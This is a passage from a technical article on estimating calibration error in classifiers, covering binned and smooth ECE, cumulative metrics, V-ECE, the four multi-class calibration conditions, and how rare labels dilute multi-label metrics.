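Smoothing does not remove the upward bias that noise causes, because the integral is still over absolute values. For a calibrated detector with 10,000 scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, the smooth ECE would be roughly 0.014, and the ECE with 15 equal-mass bins about 0.012.

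Błasiok and Nakkiran acknowledge that one bin per value is reasonable when a detector outputs only a few values, such as multiples of 10 percent. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) criticises the accompanying diagram because it leaves out sharpness, the information that a recalibration method preserves. The paper found histogram binning and isotonic regression much harder to compare without sharpness.

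Lane lists another metric called smooth ECE, which smooths the outcomes with a fixed bandwidth of 0.01. Smooth calibration error, which uses restricted weights, differs from both smooth ECE metrics.

### Cumulative differences

The cumulative method of Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues needs neither bins nor a kernel. Sort the items by score and keep a running total of the residuals, divided by the number of items:

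C_k = (1/n) Σ (yⱼ − pⱼ), summed over the k items with the lowest scores.

On a plot of C_k against k/n, the slope over any stretch is the observed frequency minus the average score in that stretch. The line stays close to zero if the detector is calibrated. It rises where the scores are too low and falls where they are too high.

For the thousand items, the line climbs to 0.03 over the 600 items at 0.1, returns to 0 over the 300 at 0.5, and falls to −0.01 over the 100 at 0.9. (This ignores small fluctuations among items with equal scores, which the method orders randomly.) *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions* defines two metrics from such a plot. ECCE-MAD is the line's largest distance from zero, here 0.03. ECCE-R is its highest point minus its lowest, including the starting point at zero, here 0.04. ECCE-R is also the largest total miscalibration over any unbroken range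 of scores. Here that range is 0.5 to 0.9, where the scores predict 40 more positives than occur.

The noise in these metrics is easy to predict. For a calibrated detector, the standard deviation of the line's endpoint is √(Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ))/n. In large samples, the average ECCE-MAD is 1.25 times this value and the average ECCE-R is 1.60 times this value. For the thousand items, the standard deviation is 0.012, so a calibrated detector would have an average ECCE-R of about 0.019, roughly half this detector's ECCE-R. As the sample grows, both metrics approach zero if and only if the detector is calibrated.

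This makes them good tests of whether a detector is calibrated, but they do not estimate the average gap. If the gap alternated between +0.1 and −0.1 across twenty ranges of scores, each with 5 percent of the items, the true calibration error would be 0.1, but ECCE-R on the population would be only 0.005, because each climb is followed by an equal drop. The cumulative metrics can also jump, as when the scores of *a* and *b* move from 0.5 to 0.499 and 0.501 and both metrics go from 0 to about 0.25.

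### Calibration error as the gain from recalibration

The remaining approach turns the estimation of calibration error into a prediction problem. It follows from the formula that makes the Brier score proper: items with score p and true frequency q have an expected squared error of (p − q)² + q(1 − q). If a recalibration function g replaces p with g(p), only the first term changes, to (g(p) − q)². Averaging the difference over all scores gives

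Brier score before − Brier score after = squared calibration error − average of (g(p) − q)².

The last term is zero when g(p) equals the true frequency at every score, and positive otherwise. The squared calibration error is therefore the Brier score minus the Brier score after the best recalibration. Statisticians call this a variational identity because it expresses a quantity as the best value over a set of functions. Any other g reduces the Brier score by less, so that reduction is a lower bound on the squared calibration error.

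The bound requires that g not depend on the outcomes used to measure the improvement. CORP violates this condition because it fits and scores on the same items. Cross-validation satisfies it by dividing the test items into, say, five folds, fitting g on four, measuring the improvement on the fifth, and repeating until each fold has been used once for measurement. For a fixed g, the measured improvement is an unbiased estimate of the true improvement, which is at most the squared calibration error. The average over the folds is therefore a lower bound in expectation, though an individual estimate can still be too high by chance.

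### Extending the identity to the L1 error

The same identity holds for log loss and every other proper scoring rule, each with its own measure of calibration error. No fixed proper scoring rule yields the L1 error, so in *V-ECE* Berta, Braun and colleagues obtain it by using a different rule at each score.

For yes/no detectors, the resulting estimator is the average over items of the residual y − p, with its sign reversed if the recalibrated score g(p) is below p and its value set to zero if g(p) equals p. At score p, the mean residual is q − p, where q is the true frequency of positives at that score. An item therefore contributes |q − p| on average if g(p) is on the same side of p as q, and −|q − p| if it is on the opposite side. The best possible g(p) is always on the same side as q, so with that g the estimate equals the true calibration error on average.

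The L1 estimate does not depend on how far g moves a score, but the squared estimate depends on it heavily. The table shows three recalibrations of the thousand items, with the observed frequencies taken as the true ones.

| 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 become | Squared error recovered | L1 error recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15, 0.40, 0.80 (exact) | 0.0055 | 0.07 |
| 0.16, 0.50, 0.84 (temperature scaling) | 0.0023 | 0.04 |
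| 0.20, 0.30, 0.70 (twice the needed change) | 0 | 0.07 |

The last recalibration moves every score in the right direction but overshoots so much that the Brier score doesn't improve. It still recovers the whole L1 error. Temperature scaling misses the contribution of the middle group because it cannot move a score of 0.5.

Mistakes about the side also tend to have little effect, because g is most likely to land on the wrong side when a score is almost right, and the gap there is small. The same procedure can split the L1 error into overconfidence and underconfidence by counting only the items that g moves in one direction relative to the favoured class.

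V-ECE, the estimator that Berta and colleagues recommend, fits g with temperature scaling and then corrects the result with gradient boosting. Gradient boosting adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors that remain. On a laptop, V-ECE takes about 1.6 seconds per 1,000 items for yes/no detectors, while a binned ECE takes a fraction of a millisecond.

### Why no estimator of the L1 error is unbiased

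*V-ECE* contains a short proof that no unbiased estimator of the L1 error exists, which is a reason to accept a lower bound instead. If a detector gives every item a score of 0.5 and the true share of positives is θ, its true calibration error is |θ − 0.5|.

With n independent outcomes, the only relevant information is the number of positives. Let t_j be the estimate when there are j positives. The probability of j positives is a constant times θ^j(1 − θ)^(n−j). The expected estimate is the sum over j of t_j times this probability, so it is a polynomial in θ whatever the values of t_j. A polynomial is smooth everywhere, but |θ − 0.5| has a corner at 0.5, so the expected estimate cannot equal it for every θ.

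The squared error, (θ − 0.5)², is a polynomial in θ, so two outcomes are enough to estimate it without bias. This is why the noise correction is exact for squared gaps within a bin but has no exact counterpart for absolute gaps.

### The benchmark

The true calibration error of a real classifier is unknown, so Berta and colleagues built test cases with real scores and artificial outcomes. They took the predictions of eight kinds of model on 22 binary and 21 multi-class tabular datasets, which gave 176 binary and 168 multi-class classifiers. For each classifier, they fitted TabICLv2, a neural network for tabular data, to predict the outcome from the scores. They then treated TabICLv2's predictions as the true frequencies and used them to draw three new sets of outcomes for the test items. The test sets had between 915 and 10,177 items.

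The comparison covered 17 estimators on the binary classifiers and 5 on the multi-class ones. Most estimators that fit and measure on the same items overestimated the binary L1 error on 69 to 98 percent of the draws. The variants of V-ECE, which differ only in the recalibration function, overestimated it on 13 to 34 percent.

The appendix breaks down the binary case in detail, though its figures differ somewhat from those in the main text. "Ratio" is the median of the estimate divided by the true error, and "too high" is the share of draws in which the estimate exceeded the true error.

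| Estimator | L1: ratio | L1: too high | Squared: ratio | Squared: too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-ECE | 0.84 | 27% | 0.48 | 16% |
| Noise-corrected ECE | – | – | 0.97 | 45% |
| ECE, 15 equal-mass bins | 1.21 | 75% | 1.39 | 66% |
| ECE, 15 equal-width bins | 1.33 | 88% | 2.54 | 94% |
| Smooth ECE | 1.43 | 87% | – | – |
| Isotonic regression, scored on the same items | 1.97 | 98% | 4.31 | 99% |
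| Kernel estimate | 2.20 | 97% | 7.05 | 98% |

In the squared column, the isotonic regression row gives CORP's miscalibration term. Removing fixed bins is evidently not enough to remove the upward bias, because the three other bin-free methods in the table overestimated the L1 error by more than either version of ECE did. The comparison is slightly unfair to smooth ECE, since its target is not exactly the L1 error.

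For the binary L1 error, the main text reports no significant difference in accuracy between equal-mass ECE and V-ECE. V-ECE is more accurate in the appendix results, where its absolute errors add up to 22 percent of the total true error, compared with 28 percent for equal-mass ECE.

V-ECE recovers much less of the squared errors than of the L1 error, as expected from the algebra. In the main text, the median recovery is 0.84 for the binary L1 error, but only 0.37 for the binary squared error (0.48 in the appendix) and 0.30 for the multi-class squared error (0.34 in the appendix). V-ECE ranks significantly ahead of the noise-corrected ECE on the binary squared error in the main text, but the appendix shows no significant difference. A user who needs only the binary squared error therefore has little reason to prefer V-ECE, which is slower.

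With several classes, V-ECE was the most accurate estimator for all three types of error in the test, and its median recovery of the L1 error was 0.72. The comparison was limited, however, because three of the other four estimators were versions of V-ECE with different recalibration functions, and the fourth, the kernel estimate, was too high on 99 percent of the draws.

A biased estimator can still rank models correctly if it overestimates their errors by similar amounts. Berta and colleagues ranked the eight models on each data set by estimated and by true L1 error. In the binary case, the average rank correlation was 0.73 for smooth ECE and 0.62 for V-ECE. In the multi-class case, V-ECE had the highest average, 0.82.

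Berta and colleagues caution that the frequencies treated as true come from a fitted model, whose estimation noise may make the curves rougher, and so harder to recover, than those of real classifiers. Miscalibration may also look different in other kinds of models and data. Many of the binary classifiers were well calibrated, with a median true L1 error of 0.012, so the binary results mostly describe small errors, where all the estimators are least accurate.

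## Multi-class detectors: the top class, each class or all classes together

A multi-class detector outputs a probability for each class, but the usual ECE uses only the largest one. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* gives an example where the other probabilities matter. For the same image, one classifier assigns 0.9 to "no creature", 0.1 to "person" and 0 to "animal", while another assigns 0.9, 0 and 0.1. ECE treats the two outputs as identical, although a self-driving car might need to respond to them differently.

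### Four conditions

Let pₖ be the probability that the detector gives to class k, and let c be the class with the highest probability, which is the predicted class. Calibration can then mean any of four things:

- Top-class calibration: P(Y = c | p_c = s) = s. Among items whose highest probability is s, the predicted class is right for a share s.
- Top-label calibration: P(Y = c | p_c = s, c = k) = s for every k. The same holds separately for the items that the detector calls A, the items it calls B, and so on.
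- Classwise calibration: P(Y = k | pₖ = s) = s for every k. Among items that get probability s for class k, a share s belong to class k, whether or not k is the predicted class.
- Canonical calibration: P(Y = k | p = v) = vₖ for every k. Among items that get the whole vector v, the classes occur with exactly the frequencies in v.

Papers use different names for top-class calibration. Guo and colleagues called it "perfect calibration", many later papers call it confidence calibration, and Lane calls it top-label calibration. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2021) gave that last name to the stricter condition. A published "top-label ECE" can therefore be either measure, depending on whether the calculation separates the items by predicted class.

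### Errors that cancel between classes

Suppose a detector labels 500 items A and 500 items B, always with a probability of 0.8. It is right on 90 percent of the A items and 70 percent of the B items. That makes 450 + 350 = 800 correct out of 1,000, which matches its confidence of 0.8, so the top-class ECE is 0. But its confidence is 0.10 too low for the A items and 0.10 too high for the B items, so the top-label error is 0.1.

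The difference matters to anyone who acts on the calls. If false alarms are again four times as bad as misses, acting on calls at 0.8 should break even. Acting on the A calls yields 450 hits and 50 false alarms, which are as bad as 200 misses, so the net gain is 250. Acting on the B calls yields 350 hits and 150 false alarms, a net loss of 250.

Gupta and Ramdas illustrate the argument with a patient who learns that she has disease D with probability 0.6. She can conclude from top-class calibration only that 60 percent of all patients given a probability of 0.6 for some disease had that disease. She wants to know what share of the patients told "D, 0.6" had D. In their example, the detector is right for 20 percent of the patients with one diagnosis and 100 percent of those with the other, so the top-class error is 0 and the top-label error is 0.4.

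Pooling the predicted classes can hide errors but can't add any, for the same reason as merging two bins, so the top-class error is never larger than the top-label error. A detector can even reach perfect top-class calibration when its highest probabilities carry no useful information about individual items. This happens if each highest probability is replaced with the detector's overall accuracy and the remainder is shared equally among the other classes. The predicted classes stay the same as long as the accuracy is better than a uniform guess.

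Gupta and Ramdas found a milder form of the problem in a ResNet-50 image classifier tested on CIFAR-10. Among images with a confidence between 0.5 and 0.6, average confidence and accuracy nearly matched, but the network was right about 20 percent of the time when it predicted one class and about 90 percent when it predicted another. In the top bin, which held 92 percent of the images, average confidence and accuracy differed by about 0.01 overall, but by about 0.05 for a class that made up roughly 8 percent of all predictions. Sampling noise for the roughly 800 images in that group would typically be only about 0.01.

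Across four networks, the top-label ECE was often two to three times the top-class ECE. That ratio alone is weak evidence of miscalibration, because a perfectly calibrated network would show a similar one. Dividing each bin among ten equally common predicted classes multiplies the noise by √10, or about 3.2.

### Which conditions imply which

Canonical calibration implies the other three. Items with a probability of 0.3 for class k may have many different vectors, but if class k occurs 30 percent of the time among the items with each vector, it also occurs 30 percent of the time among all these items. By the same averaging, top-label calibration implies top-class calibration, but the A/B detector shows that the reverse is false.

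A detector can satisfy top-label calibration without satisfying classwise calibration, because top-label calibration ignores every probability but the highest. Suppose a detector always gives 0.9 to "no creature", 0.1 to "person" and 0 to "animal", and the true frequencies are 0.9, 0 and 0.1. It satisfies top-label calibration, but its probabilities for "person" and "animal" are each wrong by 0.1.

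Silva Filho and colleagues describe top-class, classwise and canonical calibration as increasingly strict, but acknowledge rare exceptions. Here is one, with four classes and two equally common output vectors:

| Output for A, B, C, D | True frequencies |
|---|---|
| 0.40, 0.10, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.50, 0, 0.25, 0.25 |
| 0.40, 0.10, 0.50, 0 | 0.30, 0.20, 0.50, 0 |

Class A always gets a probability of 0.40 and occurs 40 percent of the time, class B always gets 0.10 and occurs 10 percent of the time, and the probabilities for C and D also match their frequencies exactly. The detector is therefore classwise calibrated. But it predicts A only when it outputs the first vector, and that prediction is correct 50 percent of the time instead of 40. A classwise calibrated detector can't have this error at predicted probabilities above 0.5, because a class with more than half the probability is always the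 predicted class.

A detector can meet the other three conditions and still fail the canonical one. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* constructs a three-class detector whose outputs are the six orderings of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, all equally common. When it outputs (0.1, 0.6, 0.3), the true frequencies are 0, 0.7 and 0.3. When it outputs (0.3, 0.6, 0.1), they are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. Class 2 gets 0.6 in both cases and occurs 60 percent of the time on average, so checking one class at a time reveals no fault. Yet each of the six vectors assigns 0.1 of the probability to the wrong class. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to metrics for image analysis, also includes a case of miscalibration that only the canonical condition reveals.

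### Why the true class is the wrong way to group

A common mistake is to test calibration for each class using only the items that truly belong to it. Suppose 1,000 items get a score of 0.8 and 800 of them are positive, which is perfect calibration. The detector still looks underconfident by 0.2 on the 800 positives, where the frequency of positives is 1 by definition, and overconfident by 0.8 on the 200 negatives, where the frequency is 0.

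The mistake is harder to notice when the comparison uses accuracy. If every wrong call in the A/B example should have been the other letter, 600 items are truly A. The detector called 450 of them A and 150 B, so its accuracy on them is 75 percent, and at a confidence of 0.8 it seems overconfident about A. Its accuracy on the 400 true B items is 87.5 percent, so it seems underconfident about B. Both conclusions are backwards, because more than 80 percent of the A calls are right and less than 80 percent of the B calls are.

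A perfectly calibrated detector can fail this false test badly. Suppose it calls 800 items A and 200 items B, all with a confidence of 0.8, and is right for 80 percent of each group. Then 680 items are truly A, of which it labels 94 percent correctly, and 320 are truly B, of which it labels 50 percent correctly.

Accuracy among the true members of a class is recall, not calibration. Gupta and Ramdas's principle of conditioning on what the detector reports, rather than on the true class, avoids this error. A user who receives "A, 0.8" knows the predicted class and the probability, but not yet the true class.

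### Why classwise ECE shrinks as classes are added

Kull, Kängsepp and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond temperature scaling*, measure classwise calibration by computing an ordinary yes/no ECE for each class against the rest and averaging over the K classes:

classwise ECE = (1/K) Σₖ Σ_b (n_bk/n) |mean pₖ in bin b − frequency of class k in bin b|,

where n_bk is the number of items in bin b for class k. With many classes this average has to be small, whatever the detector does:

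1. The gap between two numbers that are not negative is at most their sum. In each bin, the gap is therefore at most the mean probability plus the frequency.
2. Averaged over the bins, the ECE of class k is at most the mean probability of class k plus its base rate.
3. The mean probabilities of all classes add up to 1, and so do the base rates. The K separate ECEs therefore add up to at most 2.
4. Their average is at most 2/K.

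The limit on classwise ECE is 0.2 for ten classes and 0.002 for 1,000. A detector reaches the limit if it is completely certain and wrong about every item. With 1,000 classes, such a detector would have a classwise ECE less than half the 0.0046 that Gupta and Ramdas measured for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10.

The A/B detector shows the same effect. If the remaining 0.2 always goes to the other letter, each of the two classes has an ECE of 0.1, so the classwise ECE, which is their average, is also 0.1. Adding 998 classes that never occur and always get a probability of 0 leaves the predictions as useful as before, but lowers the classwise ECE to 0.2/1,000 = 0.0002.

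The limit also helps to catch errors in published figures. Kull and colleagues report a classwise ECE of 0.186 for a network on CIFAR-10 after temperature scaling. That would be close to 0.2, the worst possible value under their formula, so the figure is probably on another scale.

### Thresholds, sums and separate reports

One remedy is to ignore probabilities below a threshold, such as the 0.01 or 0.001 that Nixon and colleagues suggest. In the A/B example with 1,000 classes, averaging over the two classes that still have predictions brings the result back to 0.1. But a threshold of 0.01 also excludes a class that is predicted with probability 0.005 and occurs 5 percent of the time, which may be an error the user needs to know about. A detector can also improve its result by lowering poorly calibrated probabilities to below the threshold.

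Adding the K separate ECEs instead of averaging them gives a measure that ranges from 0 to 2 for any number of classes. The A/B detector then gets 0.2 with or without the 998 extra classes. But the sum is no longer an average gap, and it accumulates noise from every class. If a calibrated detector gives each of 1,000 equally common classes a probability close to 0.001, noise alone would bring the sum to about 0.44 with 50,000 items and 15 equal-mass bins per class.

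Summing the per-class ECEs instead of averaging them can reverse a comparison. Before recalibration, the four networks of Gupta and Ramdas had average classwise ECEs of 0.0044 to 0.0059 on CIFAR-10 and 0.0019 to 0.0024 on CIFAR-100, so they look better calibrated on CIFAR-100, the harder task. Multiplying by the number of classes gives sums of 0.044 to 0.059 on CIFAR-10 and 0.19 to 0.24 on CIFAR-100. The sums rise about fourfold or more, as do the networks' top-label ECEs.

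Some of that rise must be noise too. CIFAR-100 has 10,000 test images, and 15 bins for each of 100 predicted classes split them into as many as 1,500 groups. If the images were spread evenly over the groups and every confidence were 0.8, a perfectly calibrated network would have an expected top-label ECE of about 0.12. The real images are spread less evenly, which lowers the noise, but noise probably still accounts for much of the measured 0.10 to 0.13.

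Reporting each class separately avoids averaging or summing across classes. Kull and colleagues recommend a reliability diagram for each class, and Nixon and colleagues found that the calibration error of a network on CIFAR-100 varied considerably between classes. A reader can look at every diagram when there are ten classes, but with 1,000, a test that wrongly flags 5 percent of calibrated classes would flag about 50 even if all of them were calibrated. Rare classes also tend to look well calibrated, because the ECE of a class cannot exceed its mean predicted probability plus its base rate.

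Another option is to reduce the number of classes before measuring calibration. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* combines the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into three groups and adds up the probabilities within each, so that the calibration of the whole three-part vector can be plotted. This is informative if the groups match users' decisions, but it doesn't measure errors between classes in the same group.

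### Why binning fails for whole vectors

The possible outputs of a K-class detector form a simplex, the set of all vectors of K non-negative numbers that add up to 1. For two classes, the simplex is a line segment, which is easy to divide into bins. For three, it is a triangle, and each further class adds a dimension.

The number of bins then grows rapidly with the number of classes. If each probability is a multiple of 0.1, there are 66 possible vectors for three classes, 92,378 for ten and more than 40 trillion for 100. With ten classes, a test set of 10,000 images would leave most of the bins empty. Real outputs cluster in a few parts of the simplex, so some bins would hold many images, but many of the other images would be alone or nearly alone in their bins, too few to give useful observed frequencies.

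Wider bins again allow calibration errors of opposite sign to cancel. Gupta and Ramdas describe a scheme that first sorts probability vectors by which class has more than half the probability and puts vectors with no such class in one extra bin. That extra bin covers a quarter of the simplex for three classes and 98 percent for ten. They prove that, in general, either the number of bins or the size of some bin must grow exponentially with the number of classes.

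They also tried bins that hold equal numbers of items, splitting off the items with the highest probability for one class, then for the next, and so on. This avoids empty bins, but items in the same bin can still have very different probability vectors. On a three-class version of a forest-cover data set with 581,012 records, all their schemes improved the calibration of a simple model by similar amounts. They expect such schemes to work reasonably well only up to about five classes.

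Other estimators, such as the Dirichlet kernel and the multi-class version of V-ECE, avoid bins but need assumptions about how the true frequencies vary. *Calibration tests in multi-class classification* proposes kernel-based measures whose unbiased and consistent estimators can serve as test statistics. *Metrics reloaded* describes their values as hard to interpret and the kernel as difficult to choose. These measures are better suited to testing whether a detector is miscalibrated than to showing by how much.

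The square root of the summed Brier score is an upper limit on the L2 canonical error, because the summed Brier score equals the squared canonical error plus a refinement error that is never negative. The limit can be very loose. For the detector with six output vectors, the canonical error is 0.14 and the square root of the Brier score is 0.73.

Researchers have to choose between several imperfect estimators on real data, where the true calibration error is unknown. Gruber and Bach (2024), in *Optimizing Estimators of Squared Calibration Errors in Classification*, turn the estimation of the squared calibration error into a regression problem on pairs of items. Each estimator then has a mean squared prediction error, which researchers can calculate on held-out data to compare estimators and tune settings such as the bandwidth. The method covers canonical calibration, but it requires splitting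 the evaluation data into training, validation and test sets.

### How the choice changes the winner

Nixon and colleagues compared two forms of histogram binning on ImageNet, one with shared bins for all classes and one with separate bins for each class. Ordinary ECE was 0.067 before recalibration, 0.015 with shared bins and 0.083 with separate bins, so separate bins seemed to make calibration worse. A version of ECE that differs only in treating each class separately was 0.224 before recalibration, 0.181 with shared bins and 0.156 with separate bins, so separate bins did best on that measure. The better method also depended on the measure on CIFAR-10. On each measure, the method that groups the data in the same way as the measure scores better, and with 1,000 classes the class-by-class figures must be very noisy.

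Calibration can improve without changing a top-class measure, as a comparison of temperature scaling and vector scaling shows. Temperature scaling uses one temperature for all logits, while vector scaling multiplies each class's logit by its own factor and adds a constant. In the A/B example, the best temperature is 1, because any other value would move the A and B calls in the same direction. Vector scaling can raise the A calls to 0.9 and lower the B calls to 0.7, which calibrates both exactly. The top-class error is 0 with either method, but the top-label error is 0.1 with temperature scaling and 0 with vector scaling.

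Similarly, temperature scaling left two of Gupta and Ramdas's four networks on CIFAR-10 unchanged, but vector scaling reduced their classwise ECE by about a fifth. Across both image collections, vector scaling had a lower top-label ECE in all eight comparisons, though sometimes by only 0.001, and a lower classwise ECE in seven, with one tie. Gupta and Ramdas's comparison with vector scaling does not include top-class ECE.

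The results for ResNet-50 contain a sharper disagreement:

| Recalibration | Top-label ECE, CIFAR-10 | Classwise ECE, CIFAR-10 | Top-label ECE, CIFAR-100 | Classwise ECE, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.025 | 0.0046 | 0.118 | 0.0022 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.0042 | 0.114 | 0.0020 |
| Vector scaling | 0.020 | 0.0035 | 0.113 | 0.0020 |
| Histogram binning per class, normalised | 0.018 | 0.0050 | 0.081 | 0.0023 |
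| Histogram binning per class, not normalised | – | 0.0028 | – | 0.0016 |

Histogram binning for each class produces probabilities that may not add up to 1, so most researchers divide them by their total. In the table, this normalised version has the lowest top-label ECE but the highest classwise ECE, higher even than the original network's. Without normalisation, the method has the lowest classwise ECE, but its output is no longer a probability vector.

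Top-label calibration also needs more data. When Gupta and Ramdas fitted separate bins for each predicted class on CIFAR-100, the top-label ECE of ResNet-50 rose from 0.118 to 0.143. They had 5,000 images for recalibration, and the network predicted one of the classes only 31 times. They expect histogram binning to be competitive when there are at least 200 images per class.

Kull and colleagues tested a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 after temperature scaling, using simulated calibrated outcomes as a baseline. For top-class calibration, 170 of 10,000 simulations had a higher ECE than the network (p = 0.017), so the test did not reject calibration at the strict 1 percent level they used. The test for classwise calibration did reject it (p < 0.0001). The network's probabilities were systematically off in opposite directions for classes 2 and 4, which a single temperature cannot correct.

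### Do the metrics agree across many networks?

Tao, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A Benchmark Study on Calibration*, examined the question on a much larger scale. They computed 102 measures for 117,702 networks, which were 39,234 designs each trained separately on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a reduced version of ImageNet with 120 classes. They compared the metrics using Kendall's rank correlation, which is negative if two metrics tend to rank the networks in opposite order.

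Most metrics ranked the networks similarly. ECE agreed with most of the others despite its known faults, and the Brier score and log loss were broadly consistent with the rest. Classwise ECE agreed less well, and with equal-mass bins it was negatively correlated with other widely used metrics on the reduced ImageNet. Tao and colleagues saw a similar discrepancy in 11 vision transformers and concluded that classwise ECE with equal-mass bins may be unreliable.

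They suspect the binning is the cause, which is plausible given the size of the bins. The reduced ImageNet has 3,000 test images, or about 25 per class. With 15 equal-mass bins, the top bin for a class holds 200 images, so it can combine all the confident predictions for that class with many near-zero ones, and errors in opposite directions cancel. The other 14 bins contain mostly tiny probabilities. The problem is much smaller on CIFAR-10, where each class makes up a tenth of the images.

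But a metric can disagree with ECE and still be reliable. Several of the metrics that agreed with ECE, including its equal-mass version and two that use no bins, also measure only the top class. They estimate nearly the same quantity, so their agreement shows that the method of estimation mattered little for these rankings, not that the top class is the right thing to measure. A network like the A/B detector would get a good result from all of these metrics.

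## Multi-label detectors with many rare labels

Henning and colleagues use MIMIC-III, a collection of clinical notes with 8,930 possible codes. A test note has only about 18 of them, so the correct answer is "no" for 99.8 percent of a detector's yes/no decisions. Most of these negatives are easy, so a measure that averages over all decisions mostly reflects the easy negatives.

### Four things to calibrate

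With n items and C labels, a detector makes n × C decisions. There are four ways to check their calibration, each suited to a different user.

| What to check | Question it answers | Who would ask |
|---|---|---|
| All decisions pooled | Of all labels given 0.8, on any item, how many apply? | An operator to whom all labels are alike |
| Each label separately | Of the notes given 0.8 for this code, how many have it? | A specialist who relies on one code |
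| The k most confident labels | Of the suggestions shown with 0.8, how many are right? | A user who sees only a shortlist |
| The exact label set | Of the label sets given 0.8, how many are right in full? | A clerk who files records unchecked |

Pooled binning puts all n × C decisions into one set of bins, where errors on different labels can cancel. Suppose a detector scores two labels at 0.5 on every item, but one label applies to 70 percent of the items and the other to 30 percent. The pooled bin has a mean score of 0.5 and an observed frequency of 0.5, so the pooled ECE is 0, even though each label's ECE is 0.2. If the bin edges are the same, the pooled ECE cannot exceed the average of the per-label ECEs.

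*Dynamic Correlation Learning and Regularization for Multi-Label Confidence Calibration* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark for image detectors that, according to Henning and colleagues, pools the decisions in this way. One of its pictures contains a vase, and the detector gives a high score to a potted plant that isn't there. Pooling can hide this kind of overconfidence about particular labels if the detector is underconfident about others.

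Recalibrating each label with its own function can correct the scores in the two-label example, if there are enough positives to fit each function. A single function for all labels has to map both scores of 0.5 to the same value, so it cannot correct both.

Checking calibration for the exact set of labels requires a probability for the whole set. The usual method multiplies the probabilities of the labels in the set by one minus the probability of each label left out. This assumes the labels are independent given the item. Suppose two labels always occur together, on half of the items, and the detector gives each a probability of 0.5 on every item. Each label is calibrated, but the product gives the set with both labels a probability of 0.25, even though that set occurs half the time.

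The product also becomes tiny when there are many labels. Henning and colleagues calculate that a detector that gave a probability of 0.99 to the right decision on each of the 8,930 codes would give the correct set a probability of about 10⁻³⁹. Their models also got the full set right for only 0.1 to 0.2 percent of the 3,372 test notes, which leaves little to test. Exact-set calibration is more realistic on RCV1, a collection of news articles with 103 topics, where their fine-tuned BERT language model got 62 percent of the sets right.

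Calibrating each label does not guarantee a calibrated shortlist. Ullah and Zhang construct a counterexample with two labels and two equally common items:

| Item | Label 1: score | Label 1: true frequency | Label 2: score | Label 2: true frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Second | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Label 1 always gets 0.7 and applies 70 percent of the time on average. Both scores for label 2 match how often it applies, so each label is calibrated. A user who sees only the top label sees label 2 for the first item and label 1 for the second. The second suggestion has a score of 0.7 but is right only 60 percent of the time, because label 1 reaches the top only when label 2 has a low score, and it applies less often on those items. In a multi-class detector, classwise calibration rules out this error for scores above 0.5. It does not do so here, because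 several labels can score above 0.5 at once.

### How negatives hide an error

Binning each label separately keeps errors on different labels from cancelling, but a label's own negatives can still hide its errors. For example, a detector might score 10,000 items for one rare label, correctly giving 9,900 of them a score near zero and giving the other 100 a score of 0.9, when the label applies to only half of those 100. The 0.9 scores are too high by 0.4 on average, but the 100 items have a weight of 0.01, so the ECE is only 0.004. The unweighted mean of the two bins' gaps is 0.2.

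Dropping the weights does not help with ten equal-mass bins. The top bin holds 1,000 items, the 100 scored at 0.9 and 900 scored near zero. Its mean score is 0.09 and its observed frequency is 0.05, so its gap is 0.04. The average gap over the ten bins is again 0.004.

The same dilution probably explains why the bird-sound detector Perch v2 had a lower ECE on eight collections of field recordings combined than on any one of them. *Uncertainty Calibration of Multi-Label Bird Sound Classifiers* (Schwinger, McEwen and colleagues, 2025) tested four detectors on these collections, computing an ECE for each species and averaging these with weights proportional to the number of positives. Perch v2 had an ECE between 0.014 and 0.225 on the separate collections, but 0.009 on the combined recordings. Overconfidence on some collections cannot have cancelled out underconfidence on others, because Perch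 v2 was underconfident on all eight.

However, combining the collections does add negatives. Suppose a species sings only in one 21-hour collection, where its ECE is 0.11. Adding the 420 hours of the other test collections, where its scores are near zero, lowers its ECE to about 0.005.

Schwinger and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that calibration seemed better for rarer species. For Perch v2 and one other detector, a species' ECE rose roughly in line with its number of samples. This pattern is weak evidence of good calibration, because a detector that gave every species a score of zero would also produce it.

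They then fitted Platt scaling for each species on the first ten minutes of each collection, and reported large improvements for nearly every detector and collection. They measured these improvements with a signed score, in which overconfidence and underconfidence cancel. Before recalibration, the detector AudioProtoPNet had a signed score of −0.012 on one collection but an ECE of 0.142, so a detector can have a signed score near zero and still have large calibration errors.

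### Brier scores of rare labels

The Brier score has the same problem. At a base rate of 1 percent, always predicting 0.01 gives a score of 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. On the MIMIC-III test notes, a detector that gave every code a probability of zero would have a mean Brier score of 0.002 over the labels.

In the example with 10,000 items, suppose the 9,900 low scores are exactly 0 and correct. The Brier score is then 0.0041, and lowering the other 100 scores from 0.9 to 0.5 reduces it to 0.0025. This change is small in absolute terms, but the Brier skill score, which compares the detector with a constant forecast of the base rate, rises from 0.18 to 0.50.

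Averaging raw Brier scores over labels lets the common labels dominate. Suppose one label has a base rate of 50 percent and another of 1 percent, and a detector always predicts the base rate for both. Predicting the rare label perfectly would lower the mean Brier score by 0.005. Lowering the common label's score from 0.25 to 0.24 would do the same. The first improvement would raise the mean of the per-label skill scores by 0.50, and the second would raise it by only 0.02.

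Skill scores are unstable for labels with few positives in the test set and undefined for labels with none, because the uncertainty term is then zero. In MIMIC-III, more than half of the codes have no skill score, since only 4,085 occur in the test notes. For a code with a single positive among the 3,372 notes, ten false alarms at a predicted probability of 0.9 push the skill score below −7, and one such code can outweigh many good ones in the mean. Dividing the sum of all labels' Brier scores by the sum of their uncertainty terms gives a stable figure, but the common labels dominate it again. Separate means for common, medium and rare labels lose less information, provided that labels with only a handful of positives are excluded.

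### Scoring only the shortlist

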